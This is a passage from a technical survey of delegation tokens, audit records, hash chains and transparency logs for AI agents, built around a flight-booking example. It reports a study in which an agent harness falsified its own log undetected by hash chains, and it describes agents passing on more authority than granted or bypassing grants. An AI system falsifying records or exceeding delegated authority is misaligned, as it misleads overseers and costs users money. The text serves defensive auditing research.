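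Prakash's system rejected all 600 attacks in its tests. In a deployment that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. Each handover adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token. The results come from the system's designer and cover only six categories of attack, but they are strong evidence that signed chains are fast enough to use.

*AgentCap* (2026) has a similar design and checks the chain from the last grant back to the first. At each step, it verifies the signature, compares the permissions with those of the previous grant and checks whether the grant has been revoked. Revoking one grant invalidates every grant after it. If the traveller withdraws permission at 14:00, the agency's agent can't use its own grant at 14:05, as long as the airline knows about the withdrawal by then.

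### Permissions signed by the user

A chain that preserves the traveller's limit perfectly is of little use if the traveller never agreed to the limit. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose three tokens that connect the agent to a person:

- The user's ID token, the same kind that people already use to sign in to websites, identifies the traveller.
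- An agent-ID token describes the agent and may list its abilities and limitations.
- A delegation token, which the traveller signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

South and colleagues use a flight purchase as an example. The traveller signs in with an identity provider such as Google, registers the agent there, and issues a delegation token. The airline can check this token with the provider, along with the ID tokens for the traveller and the agent. Putting a credit card number and a budget in the agent's prompt would leave the card exposed if someone tricked the agent, so they would rather have a booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit.

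South and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate an instruction like "book me something cheap" into structured permissions for the user to correct and approve. If one agent passed the task to another, the second would reply with its own structured interpretation, which the user or the first agent would have to approve. Either could reject a reply such as "any cabin, at most 2,000 euros".

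The paper leaves testing the translations to future work and acknowledges that users may miss subtle errors. Asking for approval too often causes "prompt fatigue", where people click "yes" without reading. The paper also lists repeated sign-ins as a drawback.

A limit that the other party can read could change who is liable when something goes wrong. The legal doctrine of apparent authority can make a principal responsible for acts that a reasonable outsider would think the agent had permission to perform. South and colleagues expect verifiable delegation to reduce the need for this doctrine. An airline that had received the limit "economy, at most 300 euros" would probably struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the traveller had authorised business class.

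But the traveller also depends on the company that runs their agent. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, notes that this company usually has the only record of what the user authorised. Nelson's draft would have the user sign a receipt before the agent does anything. The receipt contains:

- the allowed and denied actions, in a structured format with no natural language
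- prohibitions that the company can't override
- a start and end time
- a hash of the company's instructions to the agent

The receipt goes into an append-only log before the agent starts. If the company later adds "prefer airlines that pay us commission" to the prompt, the hash will no longer match, but it will match if that line was already there when the traveller signed. The draft requires the receipt to include the instructions or point to a verifiable copy, so an auditor could find the line, but few travellers would read it before signing.

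Most people also don't know which operations a booking requires. Nelson proposes running the agent in a sandbox first, recording everything it tries to access, and showing the user a plain-language summary to approve. If the real booking needs something the trial run didn't, the user can sign an additional receipt for that one action. When the agent delegates, it issues a sub-receipt that refers to the original and can only narrow what the original authorizes.

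Some retailers could not take part in a scheme that relies on OAuth. Sweeney (2026), who is building a delegation tool for consumers, points out in a mailing-list message that shopping agents often deal with retailers that have no OAuth server and recognise customers only by a browser cookie. *HDP* (2026) needs no such server because it puts the human's authorisation and all later handovers in one token that anyone can verify offline. But according to Donno and colleagues' comparison, *HDP* leaves each application to enforce the narrowing of authority.

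### Chains that cross companies

An airline may never have heard of the agency whose agent is contacting it for the first time. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that would let every service along a chain trace the chain back to the original person. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) sets out ten requirements for closing this gap. The airline should be able to verify from the chain itself that nobody widened the permissions or changed the principal, without needing an agreement specific to that agency or calling the agency's servers for every request.

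These requirements partly conflict. An airline that doesn't call the agency can't know that the traveller withdrew permission ten seconds ago. Reece proposes that the airline keep a local copy of revocation data and refuse requests once that copy is too old. The airline also has to verify, at least once, that the agency's key belongs to the real agency. Reece considers this first check unavoidable but notes that later key changes can build on it.

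Some actions need fresh approval from a person. The traveller might say "ask me before spending more than 300 euros", and Reece requires this condition to survive every handover. The approval must apply to one particular ticket, and the airline must accept it only once. A refused attempt must not use up the approval, or a faulty agent could keep wasting the traveller's approvals. Two outside developers reported that their systems handled much of this, but neither could fully carry the condition inside the chain. One relied on the receiving service's settings, so the airline, not the traveller, would decide which purchases needed approval.

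An agent can also bypass the chain. If it has the traveller's airline password as well as a signed grant, it can log in and buy anything the account allows. The grant remains valid but plays no part in the purchase. Reece's requirements assume that the agent has no such alternative, and Reece leaves ensuring this to whoever designs the agent's environment.

### Why logs and traces fit several assignments

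Without a record of the grants, investigators can't in general work out afterwards which actions belonged to which permission. Mishra and Sharad's proof of this uses the following definitions:

- *E* is the set of recorded events.
- *R*_causal records which events caused which others, as in a trace.
- attr gives each event's details, such as the actor, action, resource, outcome and time.
- *D* is the set of delegations.
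- *R*_auth ⊆ *D* × *E* is the set of pairs (*d*, *e*) in which event *e* took place under delegation *d*.

An investigator with ordinary logs and traces sees *E*, *R*_causal and attr, but not *R*_auth. In Mishra and Sharad's example, one agent has two overlapping delegations, *d*₁ and *d*₂, and six events come from an online drive, a chat service (Slack) and a wiki (Confluence).

| Event | Action | Trace | Assigned by trace | Assigned by tool | Another possibility |
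|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | Read a file in Drive | A | *d*₁ | *d*₁ | *d*₁ |
| *e*₂ | Read a Slack channel | B | *d*₂ | *d*₂ | *d*₁ |
| *e*₃ | Read another file in Drive | A | *d*₁ | *d*₁ | *d*₂ |
| *e*₄ | Read a Confluence page | B | *d*₂ | *d*₂ | *d*₂ |
| *e*₅ | Post a message in Slack | B | *d*₂ | *d*₂ | *d*₁ |
| *e*₆ | Write a file in Drive | A | *d*₁ | *d*₁ | *d*₂ |

Every Drive event is in trace A and every other event is in trace B, so assigning events by trace gives the same result as assigning them by tool. The example presents these as two different explanations of the same records, so it fails as written. The last column repairs it. The user might have asked for a Slack update based on one file and the channel's history (*d*₁), and separately for a report based on another file and the wiki (*d*₂). The records would look the same.

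This matters if the first file was confidential. In the last column, reading that file and later posting to Slack belong to the same delegation, so the message may have leaked the file's contents. In the other columns, the two actions belong to different delegations.

The general proof applies to any records with at least two events. Dividing the events between *d*₁ and *d*₂ differently doesn't change *E*, *R*_causal or attr, because none of them contains the delegation. Different versions of *R*_auth therefore produce the same records, and nobody can recover the true one from the records alone. Six events can be assigned to two delegations in 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways if each delegation covers at least one event.

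The result follows almost immediately from the assumption that the logs omit the delegation. It also counts possibilities without weighting them by likelihood. If the traveller asked for a cheap fare to Lisbon and a business-class seat to Frankfurt, a ticket to Frankfurt almost certainly belongs to the second request. The problem is more serious when one agent handles several similar tasks at once.

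Traces don't link each action to the authority behind it, because they don't correspond one to one with delegations. One delegation can produce several unconnected traces, for example when an agent searches three airlines in parallel or retries after an error. If the agency's agent gets new permission halfway through a booking, a single trace can also cover several delegations.

### Why a session or delegation number is not enough

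Putting a session number in every log entry would not be enough to link each action to the authority behind it. The traveller's agent, the agency and the airline would each have their own session, and a failed payment might start another. Even with all the numbers, an auditor could not tell from them that the agency's session acted on authority from the traveller's session.

A delegation number is better, but Mishra and Sharad argue that it is still only a label. Somebody has to specify who may create the number, how it relates to earlier delegations, and whether a missing number means that nobody delegated the action or that the record is incomplete. They list five invariants, the last for records that will serve as evidence.

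| Invariant | What could go wrong with the flight otherwise |
|---|---|
| A delegation number always refers to the same grant | The agency reuses a number, and two travellers' purchases appear under one permission |
| Delegations and traces stay separate | A retried payment looks like a new permission |
| Each new grant stays linked to the grant it came from | The airline's record stops at the agency and never reaches the traveller |
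| Actions and resources have consistent names across systems | A search for purchases finds only one company's records |
| The number is bound to an authenticated principal and to the circumstances of its creation | A faulty agent attributes its purchase to somebody else's permission |

To maintain these invariants, Mishra and Sharad put a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway creates or checks the delegation number, ties it to the authenticated user and marks an action as "unknown" if the number is missing. It treats any information the agent supplies about its own authority as an unverified hint. But their minimal schema makes the link to a parent delegation optional. Unless sub-agents inherit the original number, a deployment could fill in every compulsory field and still break the third invariant.

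### What the experiments measured

Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents working with a million files, 1,000 code repositories and 100 chat channels. They ran each of three workflows 3,000 times. In the first, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and combines the results. In the second, it delegates work to sub-agents. In the third, it makes mistakes, retries and changes course.

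They tried to recover the delegations from ordinary records in three ways:

- The trace-only method groups events that have the same trace number. If there is none, it uses a session or task number, or leaves the event on its own.
- The time-window method groups events that occur close together. They tried windows of 5 seconds, 30 seconds and 2 minutes, and reported the best for each workflow.
- The hybrid method merges trace and session groups using time windows and the user, agent instance and tool. It approximates how security teams work today.

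Ambiguity is supposed to be the number of groupings that fit the records, so 1 is ideal. Recall is the share of a delegation's true events that a method assigns to it:

Rec(*d*) = |*E*\*(*d*) ∩ *Ê*(*d*)| / |*E*\*(*d*)|

Here *E*\*(*d*) is the set of events that really belong to *d*, and *Ê*(*d*) is the set that the method found. The table gives medians, with the 5th percentile of recall in brackets.

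| Measure and workflow | Trace only | Time window | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity, parallel reads | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
| Ambiguity, sub-agents | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
| Ambiguity, retries | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |
| Recall, parallel reads | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| Recall, sub-agents | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Recall, retries | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

Traces alone recovered only about 5% of a typical delegation in the parallel-read and retry workflows. A typical delegation was split into 35 unconnected pieces in the parallel-read workflow and 55 in the retry workflow. The sub-agent workflow was easy for traces because the simulation gave each delegation a single connected trace. It is therefore a poor guide to the flight, where three companies would probably produce separate traces.

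The other figures are harder to interpret. In their text, Mishra and Sharad attribute the ambiguity of 10,856 to the trace-only method and the recall of 0.79 to the hybrid, but their table of results gives both to the time-window method. All three methods receive the same records, so the number of groupings that fit those records should be the same for each. The reported ambiguity values must therefore partly reflect how each method forms its groups. Recall also doesn't penalise a method for including too much. Putting every event in the company into one group would score a perfect 1, so the hybrid's perfect recall is weak evidence that it works.

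Mishra and Sharad's own method has an ambiguity of 1 and a recall of 1 for every event that passes through the gateway. This follows from the setup, because the gateway records the delegation and the experiment takes its correct answers from the same place. They acknowledge this and say their aim was to measure how badly the alternatives fail. They did not test a log that had a plain delegation number but none of the other safeguards, so they support the five invariants by argument rather than by experiment.

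Perfect recall also applies only to covered events. In the simulation, each tool call had an 80% chance of going through the gateway. If these chances are independent, a delegation with 20 events, the smallest in the simulation, has a complete record only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). An auditor could still learn a lot from an incomplete record, but it might omit the purchase.

A smaller test with real tool calls, about 70,000 events in all, measured the overhead. The average record grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and the gateway added 0.01 milliseconds to a typical call and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. Queries ran at about the same speed as before but were simpler to write, needing 1 to 3 steps instead of 5 to 14 by Mishra and Sharad's count. They expect the overhead to be higher in a full-scale deployment.

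## Joining records held by different parties

A gateway like Mishra and Sharad's can record every delegation inside one company, but no single gateway covers the traveller's agent, the agency and the airline, so each party sees only its own part of the booking. Nian and colleagues list joining such partial records, without requiring any single party to hold the complete set, as an open problem. The architecture that Kühlewind and Birkholz published in September 2026 partly addresses this problem.

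### Who records what

Kühlewind and Birkholz have each participant record its own part instead of relying on a central observer. For the flight, this would work roughly as follows:

1. The traveller's app records the instruction and any approvals.
2. The traveller's agent records its decisions and the authority it hands on. It attaches a small block of data, the audit context, to its message to the agency.
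3. The agency's agent records its own part, updates the context and passes it to the airline.
4. The airline's booking system records the request as it arrived, whatever the agents later report about it.
5. All of them send their records to an audit store. They can also attach evidence about the software that produced a record, and register important records in a public log.
6. If the traveller disputes the ticket, an auditor collects the records and puts them in order.

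The last step relies on the audit context. Its trace identifier stays the same for the whole workflow, so the auditor can find every record that belongs to the booking. Its parent identifier identifies the event immediately before the current one, and its delegation chain lists the parties from the traveller to the current agent.

Parent identifiers also let auditors order events without relying on the companies' clocks. If the airline's clock runs two minutes slow, the ticket's timestamp may be earlier than the request's, but the ticket's record still lists the request as its parent.

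The context can travel in an OAuth token or in the headers of a web request. Many web services already pass trace and parent identifiers to each other using a W3C standard called Trace Context. Kühlewind and Birkholz would extend it with identity, delegation and authorisation. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for an IETF meeting session, Kühlewind (2026) says that only the data model for the records would be entirely new. The other components would extend existing standards.

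The delegation chain in the context is a plain list of names, which a dishonest agent could edit before passing it on. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore keep a separate cryptographic chain in the token's nested "act" claims and leave the method for reconciling the two chains to a later specification. Both chains identify parties but not grants, so each action record needs a link to the token that authorised the action. Kühlewind and Birkholz plan to add this link.

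Agents could also exchange records directly. Each would run its own audit store and send copies to the agent it deals with, over their existing connection. This requires more trust in the companies than an outside store does, but the agency could not quietly change a record if the traveller's agent already held a copy.

### Four types of record

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types:

- Interaction records contain prompts, responses, approvals and refusals. They also cover messages between agents.
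- Action records describe calls to tools and services, captured at the point where the action took effect.
- Delegation records state who gave authority to whom, what it covered and what limits applied.
- Authorization transition records describe changes in permission, such as a new approval, a narrower scope, a withdrawal or an expiry. Each gives the permission before and after the change, the cause, and the person or agent responsible.

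Authorization transition records let an auditor work out which permission was in force at a given moment. Suppose the traveller raised the limit to 500 euros at 14:02 and lowered it again at 14:10. By replaying the records in order, the auditor can see that the limit was 500 euros when the airline issued the ticket at 14:05. The original and final grants would not show this.

Kühlewind and Birkholz are inconsistent about who writes an action record. Their overview assigns action records to the agent and gives services a separate "service record", but their list of types has no service record and places action records at the boundary where the action took effect. Who writes the record matters in a dispute because the agency and the airline may describe the same purchase differently. In the example below, the airline's booking system writes the action record.

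### Finding where the request for a cheap fare was lost

The flight might leave these six records, all with the trace identifier `trip-71`:

| Record | Parent | Written by | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| int-1 | None | Traveller's app | Interaction | "Book me a cheap flight to Lisbon"; traveller approves economy, at most 300 euros |
| del-1 | int-1 | Traveller's agent | Delegation | To the agency's agent: economy, at most 280 euros |
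| int-2 | del-1 | Agency's agent | Interaction | Received: "cheapest economy seat to Lisbon, at most 280 euros" |
| del-2 | int-2 | Agency's agent | Delegation | To the airline's agent: any cabin, at most 2,000 euros |
| int-3 | del-2 | Airline's agent | Interaction | Received: "best seat to Lisbon, at most 2,000 euros" |
| act-1 | int-3 | Airline's booking system | Action | Issued a business-class ticket for 1,840 euros, no cancellation |

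The auditor starts with the ticket and follows the parent identifiers back. The ticket fits the message that the airline's agent received, which fits the authority in del-2. But del-2 does not fit int-2, because the agency's agent received a request for an economy seat at up to 280 euros and passed on permission for any cabin at up to 2,000. The earlier records agree with each other, so the request for a cheap fare was lost inside the agency.

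These records don't show whether the agency's prompt or its model was at fault. To find out, the auditor would need the agency's records of its model calls, in a format such as PROV-AGENT.

In full, the last record might look like this:

```
{ "event_id": "act-1", "trace_id": "trip-71", "parent_id": "int-3",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-20T14:05:00Z", "type": "action",
  "actor":        { "type": "agent", "id": "airlines-agent" },
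  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user",  "id": "traveller" },
  "action": { "type": "api_call", "target": "airline.example",
              "operation": "issue_ticket",
              "travel:cabin": "business", "travel:cancellation": "none",
              "travel:price": "1840", "travel:currency": "EUR" },
  "delegation_chain": ["traveller", "travellers-agent",
                       "agencys-agent", "airlines-agent"],
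  "authorization": { "scope": ["any-cabin", "max-2000-EUR"],
                     "expires_at": "2026-11-20T17:00:00Z" } }
```

The four `travel:` fields are additions. Kühlewind and Birkholz's own example, an agent creating a calendar entry, gives only the service and the operation's name. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found the same gap in Kasselman and colleagues' identity draft, whose minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient.

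Comparing int-2 with del-2 also depends on a shared definition of "economy". *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a study of agents that trade between businesses, warns that parties with identical records may still interpret them differently.

A record may also need more than one parent identifier. If the traveller had approved an upgrade in a separate message, the purchase would depend on both that approval and the original request, but the record has room for only one parent. The auditor would have to search the rest of the trace for the approval.

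### Why an agent's own record is weak evidence

Suppose the agency replies that the traveller did approve an upgrade, and produces an authorization transition record from 14:02 that lists the approval. The agency's own agent wrote this record, and the agency saves 1,840 euros if the auditor believes it.

Reid and colleagues recommend that each participant sign the records of its own agents' actions, but they note that a signature only commits the participant to the record's accuracy and doesn't prove that the action happened.

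Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how far such records can be trusted in *Hearsay*. They studied the harness, the software that runs an agent, calls tools for its model and usually writes the log. In 28 runs, they made one harness falsify its log while writing it, leaving out a reply from the model in half of the runs and inventing a sentence in the other half. The harness protected its log with a hash chain, a common method for detecting later changes. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the false records after the harness wrote them.

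Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. This or a similar refusal left gaps in 19 of the 28 runs in one set, and the gaps were not apparent from the saved records. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of the 365 records they had not altered were misleading, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

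Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked language models and people whether anyone had altered them. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

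### Checking it against somebody else's record

A second, independent record worked much better. Dai and colleagues used a ledger outside the harness to record what passed between the harness and the model, then compared it with the harness's own log. This identifies omissions, which appear only in the ledger, and fabrications, which appear only in the log. In the test for which they had fixed all the rules beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records.

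This is strong evidence for having a second writer, although the conditions were favourable because the researchers controlled the ledger and each altered record contained only one change. None of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

Zhao explains why signing a log cannot replace the second record. Suppose an agent sends a forbidden email and never logs it. Its log is the same as if it had never sent the email, so every signature and hash is valid in both cases. A check that reads only this log must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. In Zhao's worked example, an agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway shows four. A person using the same account may have sent the extra email, so the mismatch reveals a problem but doesn't prove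 who caused it.

For the flight, the airline's booking system is the natural source of a second record. If the agency's log shows one ticket and the airline's shows two, the auditor knows to look for a missing purchase. If the agency's log contains a cancellation request that the airline never received, the agency may have invented it or the message may not have arrived. The airline has its own interests, and could falsely claim that the agency asked for business class. This is harder if the agency's agent signs each request, because the airline can't produce a valid signature for a request the agent didn't make.

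The airline's log can't show whether the traveller approved an upgrade at 14:02, because the approval never passed through the airline. The auditor needs a record from wherever the approval took place, such as the server that issued the new permission. Zhao suggests that companies choose a second record-keeper in advance for every type of consequential action and routinely compare the two sets of records.

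*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. One component enforces the rules, records every event, and signs a summary when the session ends. Sato calls it the "sole source of audit truth". This is simpler inside one company, which can keep its agents from changing or suppressing the records. But the airline and the agency would have to agree on who runs the component, and if it made a mistake, they would have no other record to check it against. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) aims to let a neutral third party verify who asked whom without trusting either operator, which is a more suitable goal for disputes between companies.

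### Attestation and transparency logs

Kühlewind and Birkholz offer two optional ways to strengthen a record. Attestation can be used to check that the record is authentic, and a transparency log to check that it existed at the claimed time and has not changed since.

Attestation is signed evidence about the software and environment that produced a record. A security chip in the airline's server might measure the recording software as it loads and sign the measurement. A separate verifier compares the measurement with the values expected for the approved version and issues a signed result, which the airline attaches to the record. An auditor can then tell that the approved software was running, not a version modified to hide upgrades.

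Kühlewind and Birkholz use the word broadly, though, to also include a company signing its own statement. An auditor who sees that a record is "attested" should therefore check who made the attestation and what it covers. Even hardware-backed evidence describes only the recorder. If the agency's agent sends an approved recorder a false account of a conversation, the recorder will store it unchanged.

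Kühlewind and Birkholz's transparency log is append-only. It follows a design called SCITT, which Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues developed for tracing products and software (*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, 2026). A company submits a signed statement and gets a receipt showing that the statement is in the log. To protect confidential content, the company can include only a hash of it in the statement.

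If the agency invented its supposed 14:02 approval that evening, it could backdate the timestamp, but the log would show that the record arrived at, say, 19:30. An honest agency might also register a record late because of a network failure, so the delay would not prove fraud, but it would remove most of the record's value as evidence.

Neither method makes a record true. The agency could invent an approval at 14:02 and register it within a second, and the log would prove only that the false record was registered promptly. Clifford (2026) similarly notes in *The Testimony Record* that timestamps from outside authorities fix a record's content and time but don't rule out that someone wrote a different record and threw it away.

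### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Both protections against later changes use a hash function. SHA-256, a common one, turns an input of any length into a 32-byte code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same code.

In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it. If *r*ᵢ is record number *i*, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then

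*h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the agency's log has three records and somebody changes the second. This changes *h*₂, which changes *h*₃. Anyone who kept a copy of the original *h*₃ will notice that it no longer matches. But if nobody outside the agency has a copy, the agency can change the record, recalculate both hashes and present a chain that passes every check. The agency therefore has to regularly publish its latest hash or give it to an outsider.

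Hash chains are also inconvenient for proving that one record belongs to a long log. If the ticket is in the middle of a million records, the auditor has to recalculate half a million links to reach the latest hash. This requires the later records, most of which would concern other people's bookings.

A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the records in pairs. With eight records, it looks like this:

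```
                      root
             h1234             h5678
          h12     h34       h56     h78
         h1 h2   h3 h4     h5 h6   h7 h8
```

Here `h3` is the hash of the third record, `h34` is the hash of `h3` and `h4` together, and so on up to a single hash at the top, the root. To prove that the third record is in the log, the operator supplies only `h4`, `h12` and `h5678`. The auditor then does the following:

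1. Hash the third record to get `h3`.
2. Combine `h3` with `h4` to get `h34`.
3. Combine `h12` with `h34` to get `h1234`.
4. Combine `h1234` with `h5678`, and compare the result with the published root.

If the record differed by a single character, the result would not match. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the root. Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so a tree with *n* records has about log₂ *n* levels. A proof for a log of a million records therefore needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

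The operator can prove in a similar way that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged. A dishonest operator might still keep two versions of the log and show the traveller one root and the airline another. To prevent this, independent witnesses can sign each root after checking that it extends the previous one. Kühlewind and Birkholz also recommend registering records in several logs if one of them might be compromised.

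A proof that a record is in the log does not show that the operator has returned every relevant record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) gives the example of an operator that returns ten valid records and withholds ten others. The auditor can download the whole log and search it, which is slow, or query several independent logs and compare the results. The operator could also sign a statement that its results are complete, which would at least make a false answer provable.

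### What recording costs

Nian and colleagues report measurements for Aegis, a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) describe it in more detail in *AEGIS*. A small library in the agent's software intercepts each call and sends it to the gateway, which scans the contents for known attack patterns and applies the company's rules. The gateway then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for human review. Aegis signs a record of each decision and links the records in a hash chain.

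Over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. The 95th percentile was 14.7 milliseconds and the 99th was 23.1. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay is less than 1% of even a one-second response. Ten tool calls would add roughly a tenth of a second in total.

These figures come from a local deployment, so a gateway in another country would add network delay. The measured time covers extracting the call's contents, sending them to the gateway, scanning them and checking them against policy. Yuan and colleagues don't list signing or storage among these steps, so the total time may be slightly higher. A chart in the same paper gives somewhat different values, with a median of 8.1 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 20.8. Computing time is still a weak argument against keeping such records. Calls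 that wait for a person's decision can take much longer, since Aegis allows up to five minutes for one.

Signed, hash-chained records reach the top level of Nian and colleagues' four-level scale for evidence integrity. But the scale measures protection against changes, and a well-protected record can still be false, as Dai and colleagues' falsified logs show. Aegis improves on a harness that records itself, because the gateway is separate from the agent. If the agency runs both, though, the airline still has to trust the agency. Aegis also misses calls that bypass its library, and it records the agent that made a call without the full delegation chain behind it. It would show which of the agency's agents bought the ticket, but not reliably that the request came from the traveller with a 280-euro limit.

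### A receipt signed by the service

In Figuera's protocol, Sello, only the services that an agent calls write the records. For each call, the service signs a receipt for what it observed, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. The service finds the owner's encryption key in the agent's signed authorisation token, so the agent can't substitute a different key. The owner later searches the log using a hash of the same token. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge a receipt without the service's private key.

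| | Kühlewind and Birkholz | Sello |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the records | User, agent and service | The service that receives the call |
| How records link together | Trace identifier, parent identifier and delegation chain | Hash of the authorisation token |
| Main contents | Parties, operation and authority | Type of action, result, time, and hashes of the input and output |
| Who can read them | Authorised auditors | The agent's owner |
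| Maturity | Early draft with placeholder field names | Working code, but no services have adopted it |

Sello needs little computing time or storage. On a laptop with a simulated log, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. A complete receipt is 467 bytes. Figuera did not measure the delay of submitting receipts to a real log, but a service could submit them after it has answered the agent.

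For the flight, Sello would give the traveller good evidence of what the airline did but poor evidence of how the request reached it. A receipt contains no parent identifier and no record of the traveller's instruction, so it would not show that the agency raised the limit. The traveller might not even find the receipt, because looking it up requires the exact token that the agent presented, and the agency's agent would probably have exchanged the traveller's token for a new one before contacting the airline. The traveller would then need a copy of the new token from the agency, which has a reason to withhold it.

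Sello would therefore work better as one part of Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture than as a replacement for it. The airline could issue a signed receipt as its service record and add the trace identifier, the parent identifier and the fare conditions, since the receipt format already allows extra fields.

### Problems the architecture does not solve

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge they have no solution for a service that refuses to record what happened. If the airline keeps no usable record of the request, the auditor has to rely on the agency's account of what it asked for. The traveller's card statement would show that somebody paid 1,840 euros, but not whether the agency requested business class or the airline's agent recommended it. Sello has the same weakness, and Figuera notes that services currently have little reason to issue receipts.

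The architecture also fails if the operators in all the roles collude, since they can agree on a false history before anyone signs or registers it. Collusion among fewer parties can also do a lot of damage. If the agency and the airline belonged to the same group, they could both record that the traveller's agent had asked for the best seat at up to 2,000 euros. The traveller's records would contradict theirs, and the auditor would know that somebody was lying but not who. One remedy is for the agency's agent to sign an acknowledgement containing the exact text of each request before acting on it. The traveller's agent could then prove what the agency had received.

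Finally, Kühlewind and Birkholz do not try to align the model behind the agent. The records might prove that the agency's model read "economy, at most 280 euros" and then authorised a business-class seat. The traveller could use them to get a refund, but the model could do the same with the next customer's booking.

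## What an auditor can establish from the records

An audit starts with a set of records and a rule. It should end with a verdict of comply, violate or undecidable and, for a violation, the name of whoever is responsible. In the flight case, the rule might be that no agent may pass on more authority than it holds. An auditor could apply it as follows:

1. Collect the records from the traveller and the three companies, and check their signatures and hashes.
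2. Find the actions that the rule covers, which here are the grants of authority.
3. Work out what happened around those actions, such as refusals, retries and approvals.
4. Compare the actions with the rule.
5. If somebody broke the rule, trace the action to an agent and the company behind it.

### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as

*V* = (*s*, *c*, ν, *r*, σ)

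where *s* is the action, *c* is the context in which it occurred, ν is the verdict, *r* is the responsible agent or chain of agents, and σ is the protection on the records. Each element depends on a different condition. The table applies the five conditions to the six flight records, assuming that the agency's software doesn't log approvals or failed attempts.

| Condition | What the records must contain | Flight records |
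|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | The relevant actions, in enough detail to reconstruct them | Met: the grants include their limits, and the ticket its price and cabin |
| Lifecycle coverage | The phases around each action, such as retries and approvals | Not met: the agency's approvals and failed attempts are missing |
| Policy checkability | Every field that the rule requires | Met only for rules that don't depend on approvals |
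| Responsibility attribution | The chain from the agent that acted back to the principal | Met: the chain runs from the airline's agent to the traveller |
| Evidence integrity | Protection against later changes | Met, if each company signs and hash-chains its records |

The agency's agent passed on more authority than it received, which looks like a violation, but the agency says that the traveller approved an upgrade at 14:02. If the agency's log covered approvals and contained none, the auditor could reject this claim. But the log never includes approvals, so the lack of an entry proves nothing, and the auditor cannot decide whether there was a violation unless somebody else recorded approvals. The traveller's app did, but a traveller who wants a refund has a reason to leave an approval out.

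Nian and colleagues measure lifecycle coverage as the share of phases that appear in the record. Suppose the agency's agent received the request, failed to buy an economy seat, asked for approval and then issued the wider grant. Its log would cover two of these four phases, or 50%. But an auditor who has only the log can't calculate this figure, because the total includes the missing phases. This makes the measure useful for testing logging software on runs where someone knows what happened, but much less useful in a dispute. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of every phase, which would expose some of the gaps.

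They also argue that a defensible verdict always needs all five conditions. This seems too strong for simple rules. If the agency had promised never to buy non-cancellable fares, its signed request and the airline's record of the ticket would prove a violation, even if retries went unrecorded.

Under the framework, a run counts as auditable if it meets a minimum score on each condition. Each deployment sets its own minimum scores, and the paper gives no guidance on how to choose them. The researchers have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. Their evidence comes from separate studies of individual mechanisms, all using tools they built. One study tested the Aegis gateway, which kept good records while adding only a few milliseconds to each call. The other two covered a scan of existing projects and a method for working without logs.

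### The scan of six agent projects

Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six open-source projects, including the programming agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them (44%) critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it. An attacker who manipulated the model could use such a tool to run a harmful command or steal data.

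These findings are only indirect evidence about auditability, because the scanner looked for security flaws in code and did not test whether anyone could reconstruct a run from its logs. Nian and colleagues reason that an insecure system is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, since an attacker who can run commands on a server can often change its logs too. But a project could have an unsafe tool and still keep an excellent record of every call to it, or have safe tools and keep no records.

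The 617 findings also aren't confirmed flaws, and only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with a later version of the same tool, an automatic check classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of these reflected OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its plugins, so the same proportion may not apply to the six projects. Still, the result is a reason to doubt their description of 617 as a conservative lower bound. Dai and colleagues' earlier finding is more direct evidence of an auditability problem, since none of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

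### When the logs are missing

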